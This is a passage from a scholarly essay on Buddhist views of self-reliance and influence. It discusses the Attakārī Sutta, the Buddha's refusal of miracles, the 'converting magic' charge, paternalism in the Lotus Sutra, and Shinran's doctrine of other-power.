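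This fits the scenes of mourning but is slightly too narrow. The Buddha tells Ānanda that the advice is for anyone who follows it "now in my time or afterwards", and in at least one discourse he gives it without mentioning a death. He seems to want monks whose practice would survive the loss of their teacher, even if that teacher is in good health. Unlike the passages about pointing the way, this does forbid something, because it means a monk should not depend on his teacher to keep practising. But it forbids less than the reliance claim does, since he can still depend on the teacher for instruction.

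### Who makes the island?

The discourse that doesn't involve a death is number 43 in chapter 22 of the *Saṃyutta Nikāya*, the canon's connected discourses. In Walshe's translation, *Attadiipaa Sutta*, those who are islands to themselves should investigate where sorrow comes from. They find that an untaught person grieves when his body, feelings, perceptions, mental formations or consciousness changes. Someone who sees that these things have always been impermanent stops grieving over them. Walshe comments that a person has to withdraw for a time to make this investigation, but adds that Buddhists would agree, in another sense, with John Donne that no man is an island.

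Buddhists analyse a person into five parts, called the aggregates. *Degrees of Freedom* (Adam, 2016) discusses the Buddha's argument that none of them is a self. If the body were one's self, it would not lead to affliction, and one could say "Let my form be thus" and have it so. Nobody can do this with the body, and the Buddha says the same about the other four. If no part of a person is under his control, it is hard to see who could make himself an island.

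Some scholars take the saying to refer to a real, eternal self. Joaquín Pérez-Remón, a Spanish Jesuit, translated it as advice to live "as those who have the self as island". Velez de Cea replies that *attā* is the everyday word for "oneself". The Buddha could use it without asserting an eternal self, just as an English speaker can say "look after yourself" without asserting that anyone has a soul.

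Velez de Cea's best argument is that the dying Buddha had just told Ānanda that he kept no secret teachings. If he then revealed an eternal self as the real meaning of his doctrine of non-self, as a defender of that self might claim, he would have kept a teaching secret through the forty-five years in which he seemed to deny it.

Another scholar, Kamaleswar Bhattacharya, argues that the self, the teaching and nibbāna must be the same thing, because the canon calls each of them an island and a refuge. Velez de Cea answers that oneself and the teaching are means, while nibbāna is the end. He cites Dhammapada 236, where "Make an island unto yourself" is a command and reaching the goal is in the future tense. The verse also supports him because an eternal self would already exist, so nobody would have to make it.

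Reading *attā* as a pronoun removes the contradiction from the sentence, but it doesn't explain how there can be effort without a self to make it.

### The brahmin who denied that anyone acts

The Buddha comes closest to this problem in discourse 38 of the "Book of the Sixes" in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*. An unnamed brahmin tells him his view, *natthi attakāro, natthi parakāro*. Bodhi's translation, in Dhamma.gift's *Self-Initiative*, is "There is no self-initiative; there is no initiative taken by others." Nizamis, in *Attakārī Sutta*, has "no self-doer" and "no other-doer". In both translations, the brahmin's view is about who acts, not whose benefit they act for.

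The Buddha asks how a man who comes and goes back on his own can say such a thing. He then asks whether there is an "element of instigation", meaning the energy with which someone begins to do something, and whether, since it exists, we can see beings who begin to do things. The brahmin says yes to both, and the Buddha tells him that this is the initiative of oneself and of others. He goes through the same steps for persistence, exertion, strength, continuation and force, and the brahmin becomes his follower for life.

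Jayarava (2015), in *a sutta on freewill*, finds the story uninspiring because the brahmin "doesn't even argue". In a Chinese version, he asks the Buddha to explain but still concedes. How good the Buddha's reply is depends on what the brahmin meant, which he never explains.

He may have been a fatalist, as *Atta,kārī Sutta* (Tan, 2004) suggests. Makkhali Gosāla, a teacher of the Buddha's time, held that destiny shapes people's lives and that their efforts can't change them. He said that fools and wise people alike run their course, like a thrown ball of string unwinding to its end. According to the canon, Makkhali too denied *attakāra*, and Jayarava notes that this word is rare, which makes a connection likely.

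One phrase seems to count against it. In Bodhi's translation, the Buddha says he has "never seen or heard of" anyone with the brahmin's view, though elsewhere he criticises Makkhali's. But Thanissaro, in *The Self-doer*, translates the words as a wish, "may I not see or hear of such a doctrine". The Pali sentence opens with *mā*, which with this form of the verb normally expresses a wish or a prohibition, so Thanissaro is probably right, in which case the phrase doesn't count against it.

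The Buddha's reply works well against someone who denies that effort exists, because the brahmin has made an effort to walk over and state his view. A more careful fatalist would admit the effort but say that destiny caused it. The Buddha doesn't answer that objection, and he doesn't need to here, because the brahmin concedes every point.

The brahmin may instead have reasoned that without a self there can be no one who acts. Nizamis remarks that some people would have expected the Buddha to approve. The Buddha's argument then depends on the step from "there is initiating" to "there are beings who initiate". If a "being" is just the body and mind in which the effort occurs, the step is sound and consistent with the doctrine of non-self. If it is an owner behind the effort, the step fails, because seeing a man walk does not show that there is an owner inside him. The argument therefore succeeds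 only on the first meaning, which is also the only one the Buddha could consistently accept.

A third possibility is that the brahmin thought efforts were real but completely determined by earlier causes. Nizamis claims that the Buddha rules this out, and that an intentional step forward is not the mechanical effect of a prior cause. But the text states only that beings begin things, and doesn't address what makes them begin.

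Scholars who want an answer have had to look elsewhere. Harvey (2007), in *"Freedom of the Will" in the Light of Theravāda Buddhist Teachings*, argues for a form of compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even though it has causes, as long as those causes include the person's own desires and deliberation. *Causation and Free Will in Early Buddhist Philosophy* defends the opposite view, that early Buddhism requires choices that earlier causes do not determine. The paper relies on a discourse in which the Buddha criticizes people who attribute every experience to past deeds, a god or chance. Gowans (2017), in *Why the Buddha Did Not Discuss "The Problem of Free Will and Determinism"*, thinks the Buddha never took up the question because he cared about ending suffering, and his account of how to end it didn't raise the question. The conversation with the brahmin fits Gowans's view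 best, since it ends as soon as the brahmin agrees that people make efforts.

### What makes an effort one's own

The philosopher Charles Goodman, whose work Harvey discusses, sums up the worry: "If you don't exist, then nothing is up to you." Harvey replies that a permanent self wouldn't help, because a thing must change to begin an action, and a permanent self can't change. He also thinks that Goodman's own evidence assumes people can act. For instance, the Buddhist poet Śāntideva tells readers to calm their anger by remembering that other people's bad behaviour has causes. He doesn't tell them that they can do nothing about their anger because it has causes too.

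For Harvey, a person is a continuing series of mental and physical events, each depending on earlier ones. An action is a person's own if it happens in that person's series. He cites a discourse in which Yama, the king of the dead, tells a wrongdoer in hell that he, not a friend or relative, did the deed. Yama's point requires only that the deed and the punishment occur in the same series.

In another discourse, a man named Kassapa asks whether suffering is made by oneself, by another, by both or by neither, and the Buddha rejects all four. He explains that "made by oneself" would imply someone who lasts unchanged from the deed to its result, while "made by another" would imply that the doer had been destroyed and an unrelated person was suffering. In the *Milindapañha*, a later Buddhist dialogue, a person is neither the same from one life to the next nor completely different. The brahmin,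 whose view may at first look the same as the Buddha's, was denying something much more ordinary, that one can tell who is walking.

This account also eases the problem about control. The Buddha argued that nobody can command the body or mind to be a certain way. People can't stop feeling sad just by deciding to, for example. But they can change conditions that will later change how they feel, and the four foundations of mindfulness are a method for doing so. The effort has to occur in the same series as the craving it is meant to weaken. In this sense the monk must do the work himself, even though he has no permanent self.

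This is a thin sense of "own", because it depends on where an effort takes place and not on what started it. Tan gives the example of someone who hears a talk and is inspired to meditate. The speaker prompted the meditation, but the listener does it. The Buddha would presumably have told the brahmin that he walked on his own even if a friend had persuaded him to go. He doesn't discuss a case where someone makes a man want to walk by means other than persuasion. But he does insist on distinguishing one person's actions from another's, so we can't use the doctrine of non-self to dismiss every worry about whether a change in someone is authentically theirs.

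## Which ways of influencing people did the Buddha use, and which did he refuse?

The Buddha wanted his followers to practise for themselves, but he also expected them to need other people. In discourse 43 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, a monk asks Sāriputta what gives rise to right view, the understanding with which the eightfold path begins. Sāriputta names two conditions: "the voice of another and wise attention". Wise attention (*yoniso manasikāra*) means attending to the causes of things, not only to how they look or feel. The Buddha names the same two conditions in discourse 126 of the "Book of the Twos" in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*.

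According to the old commentary, summarized in a note on nikaya2.pages.dev, the voice is that of someone teaching the Buddha's doctrine, and disciples need both this voice and wise attention. Only a Buddha, or a "solitary Buddha" who awakens without a teacher, manages with wise attention alone. Outside influence is never enough by itself, because a person can hear the teaching and attend to it badly.

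An earlier translator, F. L. Woodward, translated the phrase as "a voice from another world", which would exclude human teachers. Thanissaro objects in a note on Access to Insight that people in the canon often gain right view simply from hearing another person speak. He is right, but these cases don't make the second condition unnecessary, since the listeners may have attended wisely as they listened.

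In discourse 125, another's voice is also a condition for *wrong* view, together with inappropriate attention. *Voice* reports that, according to the commentary, the speaker in this case is teaching something false. The Buddha doesn't discuss what happens when a careful listener hears a false teaching, or a careless one a true teaching. But he clearly didn't think influence was good or bad in itself. In a passage that *Listening & Thinking* places beside these two discourses, he says no other external factor helps a monk in training as much as friendship with admirable people.

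### Three wonders

In the Kevaddha Sutta, discourse 11 of the *Dīgha Nikāya*, a householder named Kevaddha asks the Buddha to have a monk perform a superhuman feat. He says that the town of Nālandā is rich and crowded, and that the feat would give its people even more faith in the Buddha. The Buddha replies that he doesn't teach his monks to do this. Kevaddha keeps asking, so the Buddha describes three kinds of wonder (*pāṭihāriya*, often translated as "miracle").

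The Buddha says he is ashamed of two kinds of wonder, and disgusted by them, because a sceptic can explain them away. The first is psychic power, where a monk multiplies his body, walks through walls or flies through the air. If a believer who has seen this tells a sceptic, the sceptic can answer that the monk was using a charm. The second is mind-reading, where a monk tells people what they are thinking, and the sceptic can attribute that to a charm too.

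The remaining wonder is instruction, in which a monk tells people how to think and how not to, what to give up and what to take up. The Buddha then goes through a gradual training like the one he described to Moggallāna, and counts its results, up to liberation, as part of the same wonder. In his introduction in *Digha Nikāya*, T. W. Rhys Davids called it "the wonder of education" and thought that nobody had argued for such a thing before.

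The Buddha's objection to wonders is about evidence. A believer and a sceptic can hear about the same monk flying and explain it differently, and the flight doesn't show which of them is right. One could add that even a monk who really can fly may be mistaken about suffering. Someone who follows instruction, however, can find out whether his own greed is weakening. The Buddha doesn't say that wonders override people's judgment or take away their freedom. Instruction isn't a gentle alternative either, since the monk tells people how to think.

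He also didn't avoid miracles altogether. In discourse 24 of the same collection, which dhamma.gift's *Sutta Pitaka* has in English, a disciple named Sunakkhatta leaves him because he has performed no miracles. The Buddha replies that he never asked Sunakkhatta to follow him, so Sunakkhatta has nothing to give up. In a note, the translator points out that the Buddha condemns miracles here, as he does to Kevaddha, but that the rest of the discourse contradicts this. The Buddha goes on to describe miracles he did perform. The discourses therefore support only the claim that he refused to perform miracles on request to win faith, and thought they gave people a poor reason to believe him.

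### The converting magic

Some people thought the Buddha's teaching was itself a kind of magic. Tan (2008), in *(Licchavī) Bhaddiya Sutta*, finds the accusation in at least three discourses, and Bodhi notes on dhamma.gift that it began among the Jains, a rival religious movement. In discourse 193 of the "Book of the Fours" in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a man named Bhaddiya asks the Buddha about the rumor that he "knows a converting magic" and uses it to take other teachers' disciples.

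Before denying the accusation, the Buddha repeats the ten warnings and the questions that he put to the Kalamas. To the three motives of greed, hatred and delusion he adds a fourth, *sārambha*, which Bodhi translates as "vehemence". Tan thinks the Buddha added it with his angry rivals in mind. Bhaddiya agrees that all four are harmful and that their absence is beneficial, and he goes for refuge for life. The Buddha then asks, "did I say to you: 'Come, Bhaddiya, be my disciple'?" Bhaddiya says that he didn't, and the Buddha concludes that the accusation is false.

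This shows one difference between teaching and manipulation. The Buddha asked about things that Bhaddiya could check against his own experience. If Bhaddiya had found that greed did him good, he could have said so, and the argument would have stopped there. A spell would have worked whether or not greed was harmful. The Buddha also told him not to believe something merely because a respected teacher says it. Someone who wanted a spellbound follower would be unlikely to give that advice.

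The question about discipleship proves much less, because a skilled recruiter can trick people into joining without ever asking them to. The Buddha also asked leading questions, and none of them was about whether Bhaddiya should follow him for life. Tan's answer is that Bhaddiya had by then reached the first stage of awakening, so his own realization converted him. The discourse doesn't mention this.

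Better evidence that the Buddha wasn't recruiting comes from discourse 25 of the *Dīgha Nikāya*, which Tan also quotes. The Buddha tells a wanderer named Nigrodha not to suspect him of wanting disciples, and says, "Let whoever is your teacher remain as your teacher." Nigrodha may also keep his own rules and livelihood. The Buddha offers him a practice that removes harmful states of mind, which he can try without becoming the Buddha's disciple.

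Bhaddiya then adopts the term used by the Buddha's opponents. "Excellent is that converting magic", he says, and he wishes it would convert his relatives and everyone else, for their own welfare. The Buddha agrees. This defends the Buddha's influence by its results, and someone who made people less greedy by trickery could use the same defence. The Buddha does specify that he means conversion towards giving up unwholesome qualities, but that also describes the result of the influence rather than the method.

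In Bodhi's translation, he adds that even the great sal trees nearby would benefit from such a conversion, "if they could choose". puredhamma.netlify.app's *AN 4.193 With Bhaddiya* has "if they were sentient". The Pali verb, *ceteti*, covers both thinking and intending. On Bodhi's reading, the Buddha hints that only something that can choose can be converted, which would rule out a change that bypassed the person's will. One phrase is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since Bodhi notes that the Burmese edition lacks it.

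The two conditions for right view allow a sharper distinction than the Buddha draws for Bhaddiya. A teacher gives people something to attend to wisely and is more likely to succeed when they attend closely, while a manipulator relies on their not doing so. By this test, most of the conversation counts as teaching, because thinking harder about greed would have made Bhaddiya surer of his answers. It is less clear that thinking harder would have led him to take refuge for life.

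### Can one person control another's mind?

Later Buddhists debated whether one person can change another's mind by power alone, and the debate is recorded in the *Kathāvatthu*, a canonical book of more than two hundred disputes. According to the Pali Text Society's *Points of Controversy*, tradition attributes the book to the monk Moggaliputta Tissa in the third century BCE. Theravādins wrote it, so it records their opponents' views only as Theravādins understood them.

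The first debate in chapter 16, in the translation *Points of Controversy*, is on the claim "That one can control the mind of another." The Theravādin asks his opponent several questions:

- Can one person command another's mind not to lust, hate or be confused?
- Can he command a feeling or intention that has already arisen in the other person to stop?
- Does anyone give up lust, practise the path or master the four truths because of someone else?
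- Does one person act while another experiences the result?

The opponent answers no each time, and the Theravādin says that the opponent must therefore give up his claim. The Theravādin then quotes Dhammapada 165, whose last line appears here as "No-one is able to purify another." The dispute is about what people *can* do, so the Theravādins who compiled the *Kathāvatthu* must already have taken the verse to mean "cannot", not "should not".

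The old commentary, in the English version at theravada.vn (2020), attributes the opposing view to the Mahāsaṅghikas, an early Buddhist school that had separated from the Theravādins' forerunners. The Mahāsaṅghikas point out that some people have won power and authority, and argue that such power isn't genuine unless it includes power over other people's minds. The debate ends there, without a reply from the Theravādin.

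The argument is weak as it stands. A king has power over his subjects without controlling their thoughts, and a monk might be able to fly without being able to control anyone's thoughts. But the Mahāsaṅghikas may have been claiming less than the Theravādin attacks. The Pali word for "control" is *niggaha*, literally "holding down", and the commentary explains it as preventing an offence that involves corruption. Someone with psychic power who holds down a man's rage until his enemy has escaped has prevented a murder, but he has not made the man practise the path or understand anything, and the rage may return the next day. Most of the Theravādin's questions are about whether one person can *purify* another, so they don't address this more modest claim. Only the questions about commanding a mind address it, and there the book reports only that the opponent gave way.

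A story in the Theravāda Vinaya, or monastic code, would have been a better example for the Mahāsaṅghikas. Roja, a nobleman and friend of Ānanda's, has no interest in the Buddha's teaching. Ānanda asks the Buddha to make Roja have faith, and the Buddha says that this is not hard for him to do. He directs a mind of loving-kindness at Roja and goes indoors. Roja then runs from building to building like a calf looking for its mother, asking the monks where the Buddha is. The Buddha has changed what Roja wants without giving him any reason, which looks much more like converting magic than anything he did to Bhaddiya. But the loving-kindness only brings Roja to the door. The Buddha then teaches him in stages, and Roja gains his insight from the teaching.

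The next debate is about *paggaha*, assisting another's mind, and the commentary says that it follows the same method. The Theravādins probably meant that nobody can do another person's mental work. If they meant that nobody can help another's mind in any way, they would be contradicting the Buddha, who taught that another's voice is a condition of right view.

In the third debate, a group called the Hetuvādins hold that one person can give happiness to another. In *Points of Controversy*, they quote the monk Udāyin as saying that the Buddha has rid his disciples of many sufferings and given them "many happinesses". The Theravādin replies that they must then accept that one can also cause misery, and that people can hand their happiness over to each other. According to the commentary at theravada.vn, the Hetuvādins deny that one can cause misery because they know of no discourse that says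 so. This is a poor reason, since anyone who can make people happy can presumably make them unhappy too. They also deny that giving happiness means handing over one's own. This is a much better answer, because a musician can make an audience happy without losing any of her own happiness.

The commentary says that Udāyin was describing how happiness in others is "conditioned", and that producing it is not like giving people food. So the Theravādins deny only that a Buddha can transfer happiness to someone. They accept that his actions can be among its causes, which seems to be all the Hetuvādins needed for their argument.

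### The burning house

Mahāyāna Buddhists were more willing to describe the Buddha as influencing people through illusion. In one Mahāyāna scripture, translated by Lapis Lazuli Texts, he says that the magic of a magician named Bhadra isn't genuine and that "The Tathāgata is the one who makes true magic." The best-known story of this kind is in the third chapter of the Lotus Sutra, which the encyclopedia entry *Lotus Sutra* describes as one of the most popular Mahāyāna scriptures.

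A rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He shouts a warning, but they don't know what fire is and keep playing. He is strong enough to carry them out, but the house has only one narrow gate, so he decides against it. Instead he tells them that the carts they have wanted, drawn by goats, deer and oxen, are waiting outside. The children rush out and ask for their carts, and he gives each of them the same kind of splendid carriage, far better than the carts he promised. The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra (Sāriputta in Pali) whether the father lied. Śāriputra says no, and adds that it would not have been a lie even if the children had received nothing, because their father saved their lives. The Buddha agrees.

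The father stands for the Buddha, and the house for the world of suffering and rebirth. The three carts are three spiritual goals he has taught to different people, including the personal nibbāna the early disciples sought. The carriage is Buddhahood, which he now says he always intended for everyone. Fitting the teaching to the hearer's capacity in this way, sometimes by indirect or misleading methods, is called skillful means (*upāya*).

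The father doesn't carry his children out, so the story is consistent with the effort claim. It conflicts more with the knowledge claim, because the children run for a reason that isn't true and don't understand the danger. On the knowledge claim, deception can get people to act but can't complete their liberation, because someone who still believes in the goat cart doesn't yet know the truth about his situation. The conflict is temporary, since the Buddha has to tell him the truth at some point, and in the Lotus Sutra he does.

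The Buddha of the Pali canon does something similar in the *Udāna*, a collection of short discourses. His half-brother Nanda has become a monk but can't stop thinking about a beautiful woman. The Buddha takes him to a heaven, shows him five hundred even lovelier nymphs, and guarantees that he will have them if he stays a monk. Nanda practises hard. When the other monks call him a hired worker, he is ashamed and practises harder. He becomes liberated, then releases the Buddha from the promise. The Buddha uses one craving to draw Nanda away from another, but he doesn't clearly lie, because Nanda could have held him to his word.

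In discourse 58 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the Buddha sorts words by whether they are true, beneficial and welcome. He speaks only those that are true and beneficial, whether or not they are welcome, and he chooses the right time for them. His list omits words that are false but beneficial, such as the father's promise. The Theravāda tradition generally assumes that a Buddha could have no such words to speak. Still, in the same discourse the Buddha compares himself to a man who takes a pebble out of a baby's mouth even if it draws blood, so the image of the wise parent didn't originate in the Mahāyāna.

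In *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, Keown (1998) asks how far this image of the Buddha as a wise parent or physician encourages paternalism, meaning overriding or misleading people for their own good. He compares the sutra with modern medical ethics, using Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A doctor who deceives a competent patient into accepting treatment may do good but fails to respect the patient's autonomy. Keown criticizes what he sees as an "incipient moral paternalism" in Mahāyāna Buddhism.

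In the same volume of the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*, Reeves (1998) defends the sutra in *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Sūtra*. He argues that skillful means is an ethical doctrine because it requires people to do what will actually help someone else, not what is merely expedient. He writes that he knows of no case in any sutra where someone uses skillful means to abandon a principle for his own benefit. This clears the Buddha of selfishness, but it doesn't answer Keown, because paternalists also act for other people's benefit. Requiring that a deception really help does rule out careless paternalism, but the teacher still judges what helps.

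*Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra* (Goodman, 2011) answers objections like Keown's more directly. Goodman distinguishes weak paternalism, which applies to people who can't choose competently, such as small children, from strong paternalism, which applies to competent adults. The sutra's stories are about children and others who can't judge for themselves, but the Buddha himself misleads ordinary adults. Goodman explains this by the Mahāyāna view that ordinary people are so irrational that they resemble the insane. If that is true, deceiving them is weak paternalism. He contrasts this view with that of Immanuel Kant, who opposed paternalism and thought we must regard other people as rational, and he argues that recent psychology supports the sutra's view over Kant's.

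A person can misjudge probabilities and still be competent to decide how to live, so psychologists' findings that people reason badly in predictable ways are not enough to support the comparison with insanity. The argument also applies to teachers, since most of them are ordinary people too. Goodman accepts a version of this point about politicians, who he thinks are not qualified to deceive people for their own good, but he allows that some spiritual teachers may be.

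It is hard to know which teachers those are. The householder's test in the Caṅkī Sutta doesn't identify them, because a monk who deceives out of compassion could pass it as easily as an honest one. The children in the parable of the burning house could see that their father had been right once they were outside and saw the fire. A student whose teacher has misled him may have to rely on the teacher's word for years before he gets comparable proof.

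## Do all Buddhists hold that liberation is one's own work?

In the Lotus Sutra, a father decides not to carry his children out of a burning house, so they walk out themselves. Pure Land Buddhists believe that ordinary people can't reach liberation by their own efforts, and that a Buddha named Amida brings them to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shinran (1173–1262)*, Pure Land has the largest following of any form of Buddhism in East Asia. Shin Buddhism, the Pure Land branch that goes back to the Japanese teacher Shinran, is the largest Buddhist sect in Japan.

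### Amida's vow

The story of Amida comes from a Mahāyāna scripture, the Larger Sutra of Immeasurable Life. A bodhisattva (someone on the way to becoming a Buddha) named Dharmākara makes forty-eight vows and practises for an immense time to fulfil them. The eighteenth, which Shinran quotes in *Chapter on Shinjin*, concerns beings who sincerely entrust themselves to Dharmākara, wish to be born in his land, the Pure Land, and say his name "perhaps even ten times". If they are not born there, he vows, "may I not attain the supreme enlightenment." In the sutra he does attain it and becomes Amida, so his followers reason that the promise must hold. Anyone born in the Pure Land is certain to become a Buddha.

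Hōnen (1133–1212), a Japanese monk, taught that people could reach the Pure Land just by saying "Namu-amida-butsu", "I take refuge in Amida Buddha", and trusting the vow. This recitation, the *nembutsu*, requires no learning, meditation or record of good conduct. Hōnen's followers reported that he said it sixty thousand times a day, though he also taught that once was enough. They quarrelled over whether reciting or trusting mattered more. On either view, Amida supplies the power, but the person still has to do something, however little.

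### Trust as a gift

Shinran, Hōnen's disciple, thought that even the trust came from Amida. He called it *shinjin*, which some translators leave in Japanese because "faith" suggests a belief that people work up for themselves. His best-known sayings are in the *Tannishō*, translated as *A Record in Lament of Divergences* in the Collected Works of Shinran, which his disciple Yuien compiled after Shinran's death. According to the introduction to another translation, *Tannisho*, the first ten passages are Shinran's sayings as Yuien remembered them, and the next eight are Yuien's own replies to people who had misunderstood them. The book is therefore second-hand, but Shinran's treatises and letters agree with it about trust.

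In the postscript to the *Tannishō*, Shinran tells his fellow disciples that his shinjin, or trust, is the same as that of their teacher, Hōnen. They find this presumptuous and ask Hōnen, who agrees with Shinran because Amida gave both of them their shinjin. If trust were an achievement, a learned master would presumably have more of it than his student. For a similar reason, Shinran said that he had no disciples. Amida moves people to say the nembutsu, so a teacher can't claim credit for this or take back the shinjin of someone who leaves him.

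Shinran found this in the sutra through an unusual reading of one sentence. Earlier readers took it to mean that people who hear Amida's name should sincerely direct their own merit towards birth in the Pure Land. Shinran added honorific verb forms to the Chinese text, so that Amida does the directing and sends them his own sincere mind. A reader who thinks people can be sincere has little reason to accept this reading. The doctrine depends less on the sutra than on Shinran's view, in *Chapter on Shinjin*, that all beings have lacked a true mind since the beginningless past and so have nothing pure to direct.

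In the *Tannishō*, Shinran says the nembutsu is "not a practice or a good act" for the person who says it, because it arises wholly from Amida's power. He also tells visitors that each of them must decide whether to take it up. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Amida's power also brings about the decision.

They also make it harder to answer Moggallāna's question of why some disciples reach liberation and others don't. The Buddha could attribute the difference to the disciples, but Shinran can't, because he holds that Amida supplies the trust as well as the path. His partial answer is that nobody fails permanently. In the *Tannishō*, people who recite the name while doubting the vow are born in a "borderland" and reach the true Pure Land later, though this doesn't explain why they have to wait.

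Shin writers also differ over how separate Amida is from the believer. Ueda writes in *What is Shinjin* that shinjin is the mind of Amida, which Amida gives to people whose own minds are tainted. The scholar Alfred Bloom describes Amida as "our deepest inner reality", so on his account other-power (*tariki*) does not strictly come from outside the person. But on both views it is not the power of the person who plans and tries, so it conflicts with the effort claim.

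### Why trying gets in the way

Shinran's *Response to an Inquiry from the Nembutsu People of Kasama* defines self-power (*jiriki*) as the effort to reach the Pure Land by other practices, or by "endeavoring to make yourself worthy" through correcting one's acts, words and thoughts. It is surprising that a Buddhist would object to the second kind of effort, since it describes much of the eightfold path.

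Shinran objects to what he calls calculation. People who try to become worthy must keep judging whether they are worthy yet. If they decide they are, they think they deserve liberation, and if they decide they aren't, they worry that Amida will reject them. Either way, they stay occupied with themselves. They are also judging with the same greedy and angry mind that needed correcting. In *Chapter on Shinjin*, Shinran writes that someone who practises as urgently as if his head were on fire still produces only "poisoned" good. Saying Amida's name doesn't avoid the problem, because a person can also take pride in counting recitations. In *Reply to Shinbutsu-bo*, Shinran calls this self-power within other-power.

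This is the reasoning behind Shinran's most famous saying, in the *Tannishō*, that if even a good person reaches the Pure Land, an evil person certainly will. Good people are tempted to rely on their goodness, which evil people don't have. Shinran makes the same point by tricking Yuien, who promises to do whatever he says. Shinran tells him to kill a thousand people, and Yuien replies that he couldn't kill even one. Shinran says that Yuien can't kill because he lacks the karmic cause, not because his heart is good, and that someone else who wishes nobody any harm may end up killing a hundred people.

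The trick shows that people take credit for conduct that partly depends on their circumstances. It doesn't show that effort is useless, because effort could be one of the causes of conduct, as it is in Harvey's account of a person as a series of events. Shinran wasn't excusing murder either. When one follower argued that people should do evil on purpose because the vow was for evildoers, Shinran wrote that nobody should take a liking to poison just because there is an antidote.

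### Passions that last until death

Shinran did not promise that Amida would lessen anyone's craving in this life. In the *Tannishō*, Yuien confesses that he says the nembutsu without much joy and is in no hurry to reach the Pure Land. Shinran says he has had the same thought. He says even a slight illness makes people afraid of dying because of their "blind passions", the greed, anger and delusion they still have. Since Amida made the vow for such people, Shinran says, their lack of joy makes him surer of being saved. He adds that someone who did feel like dancing for joy might wonder whether he had any blind passions left. This is consoling, but it is poor evidence for the vow, since Shinran counts the absence of any noticeable effect as confirmation.

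A parable by Shan-tao, a seventh-century Chinese master whom Shinran quotes at length in *Chapter on Shinjin*, gives the same picture. A traveller fleeing west from bandits and wild beasts comes to a river of fire and a river of water. Between them runs a white path four or five inches wide and a hundred paces long. A voice behind him urges him to take it, and Amida, calling from the far bank, promises to protect him. The water stands for greed and the fire for anger, and they sweep over the path the whole way across. Amida gets the traveller over without drying up the rivers. A modern Pure Land writer at Buddhistdoor takes this to mean that people should leave their selfish habits alone.

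In Shan-tao's parable, the voice behind the traveller is the historical Buddha's teaching, so the Buddha still points the way and the traveller still walks. Shan-tao therefore leaves more to the traveller than Shinran does, although Shan-tao also describes the path as one of "the power of the Vow".

Shinran thought that some things change before death. In *The teaching of once-calling should not be considered false*, from the Collected Works of Shinran, he says that people are certain to become Buddhas from the moment they attain shinjin, and that this certainty is what the sutra means by "attain birth". Yuien adds in the *Tannishō* that gentleness and patience will arise in them spontaneously. But he calls it "completely absurd" to say that anyone becomes enlightened while still in a body full of blind passions. He says enlightenment comes in the Pure Land, where people are free of these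 passions and see reality for themselves. So Shinran's followers keep part of the knowledge claim, because they hold that each person eventually sees the truth directly, though only after death and not through their own effort.

Other-power therefore does not involve one person removing another's craving during life. A very large number of Buddhists believe in other-power and so reject the Theravāda claim that nobody can liberate anyone else. Their belief does not refute that claim, since nobody can observe what happens in the Pure Land.

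### Merit, empowerment and pointing out

Buddhists of nearly every tradition also give each other merit, the store of good results that comes from good deeds. In discourse 177 of the "Book of the Tens" in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a brahmin asks whether gifts made on behalf of dead relatives help them. The Buddha says that they help relatives who have become hungry ghosts, but not those who are now humans, animals, gods or beings in hell. Later Theravādins explained that the ghosts benefit by rejoicing in the gift, which is a good deed of their own. The giver provides the occasion for this deed, and the recipient gets food or a better rebirth, but not insight.

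Mahāyāna Buddhists go further and direct merit towards everyone's enlightenment. Shinran accepted that Amida can do this, but not that ordinary people can. He thought unenlightened people can't create any pure merit, according to Amida-ji (2019), a Shin temple in Romania. In the *Tannishō*, he says he has never said the nembutsu for his dead parents, because it isn't a good deed of his own that he could give them. He expects to help them after he becomes a Buddha.

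Tantric Buddhists, including those in most Tibetan traditions and the Japanese Shingon school, practise empowerment. In this ritual, a teacher introduces a student to the form of a particular Buddha or deity and authorizes the student to meditate on it. Many Tantric Buddhists believe the ritual also plants a seed of awakening, which won't grow unless the student keeps vows and does the meditation. Yuien classed Shingon as "difficult practice" for people of superior ability, so he did not regard it as another form of other-power.

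Tibetan teachers in the Dzogchen and Mahāmudrā traditions also give a "pointing-out" instruction, in which they try to show students the nature of their own minds. A teacher may ask where a thought has gone, or shout to interrupt it. These teachers hold that the mind's nature is already free of craving and that students have overlooked it. Many would say that the teacher's blessing helps students recognize it, which gives the teacher a larger part than Sāriputta gave to "the voice of another". But students must recognize it themselves, and they usually need years of practice to make the recognition last.

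### How the other schools answer

Theravādins have no reason to believe in the vow, because the sutras about Amida are not in their canon. They give devotion a lesser role. At the end of discourse 22 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the Buddha says that people who have only faith in him and love for him are bound for heaven. He mentions them last, after disciples who have made progress towards liberation or completed it. Bhikkhu Pesala likewise held, in Dhotaka's case, that faith alone is not enough. A Pure Land Buddhist would reply that Amida's land differs from an ordinary heaven because the people there are certain to become Buddhas.

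The Pali canon also has an answer to the argument that effort feeds the self. In *Saṃyutta Nikāya* 51.15, a brahmin named Uṇṇābha objects that people can't use desire to get rid of desire. Ānanda asks whether he wanted to come to the park before he set out, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. On this view, wanting to be free of craving is harmless because the wanting ends when it succeeds. This answers the charge of contradiction well, but it assumes that the effort can succeed. Shinran denied that it could in his own time, because he believed that he lived in the last age of the teaching, when people could no longer complete the older path. He could still grant that it had succeeded for the Buddha's own disciples.

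Zen Buddhists object that the Pure Land should be sought in one's own mind, not in a distant place. In the common edition of the *Platform Sutra*, the Chinese master Huineng says that deluded people recite Amida's name to be born in the west, while awakened people purify their own minds. If wrongdoers in the east recite the name to get to the west, he asks, where should wrongdoers in the west go? Shinran complains of monks who are "floundering in concepts of 'self-nature' and 'mind-only'" and who disparage the Pure Land way. He doesn't name Zen, but he means advice like Huineng's. He could reply with his argument about effort, that a person with a defiled mind has nothing clean to purify it with.

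A note attached to the *Tannishō* records that monks of the temple Kōfuku-ji denounced Hōnen to the court, which exiled him and seven disciples, including Shinran, and executed four others. Yuien nevertheless recommends a mild reply to critics. He says Pure Land followers should answer that other teachings may be excellent but are beyond people like themselves, and that nobody should obstruct them, because the Buddhas want everyone to be free.

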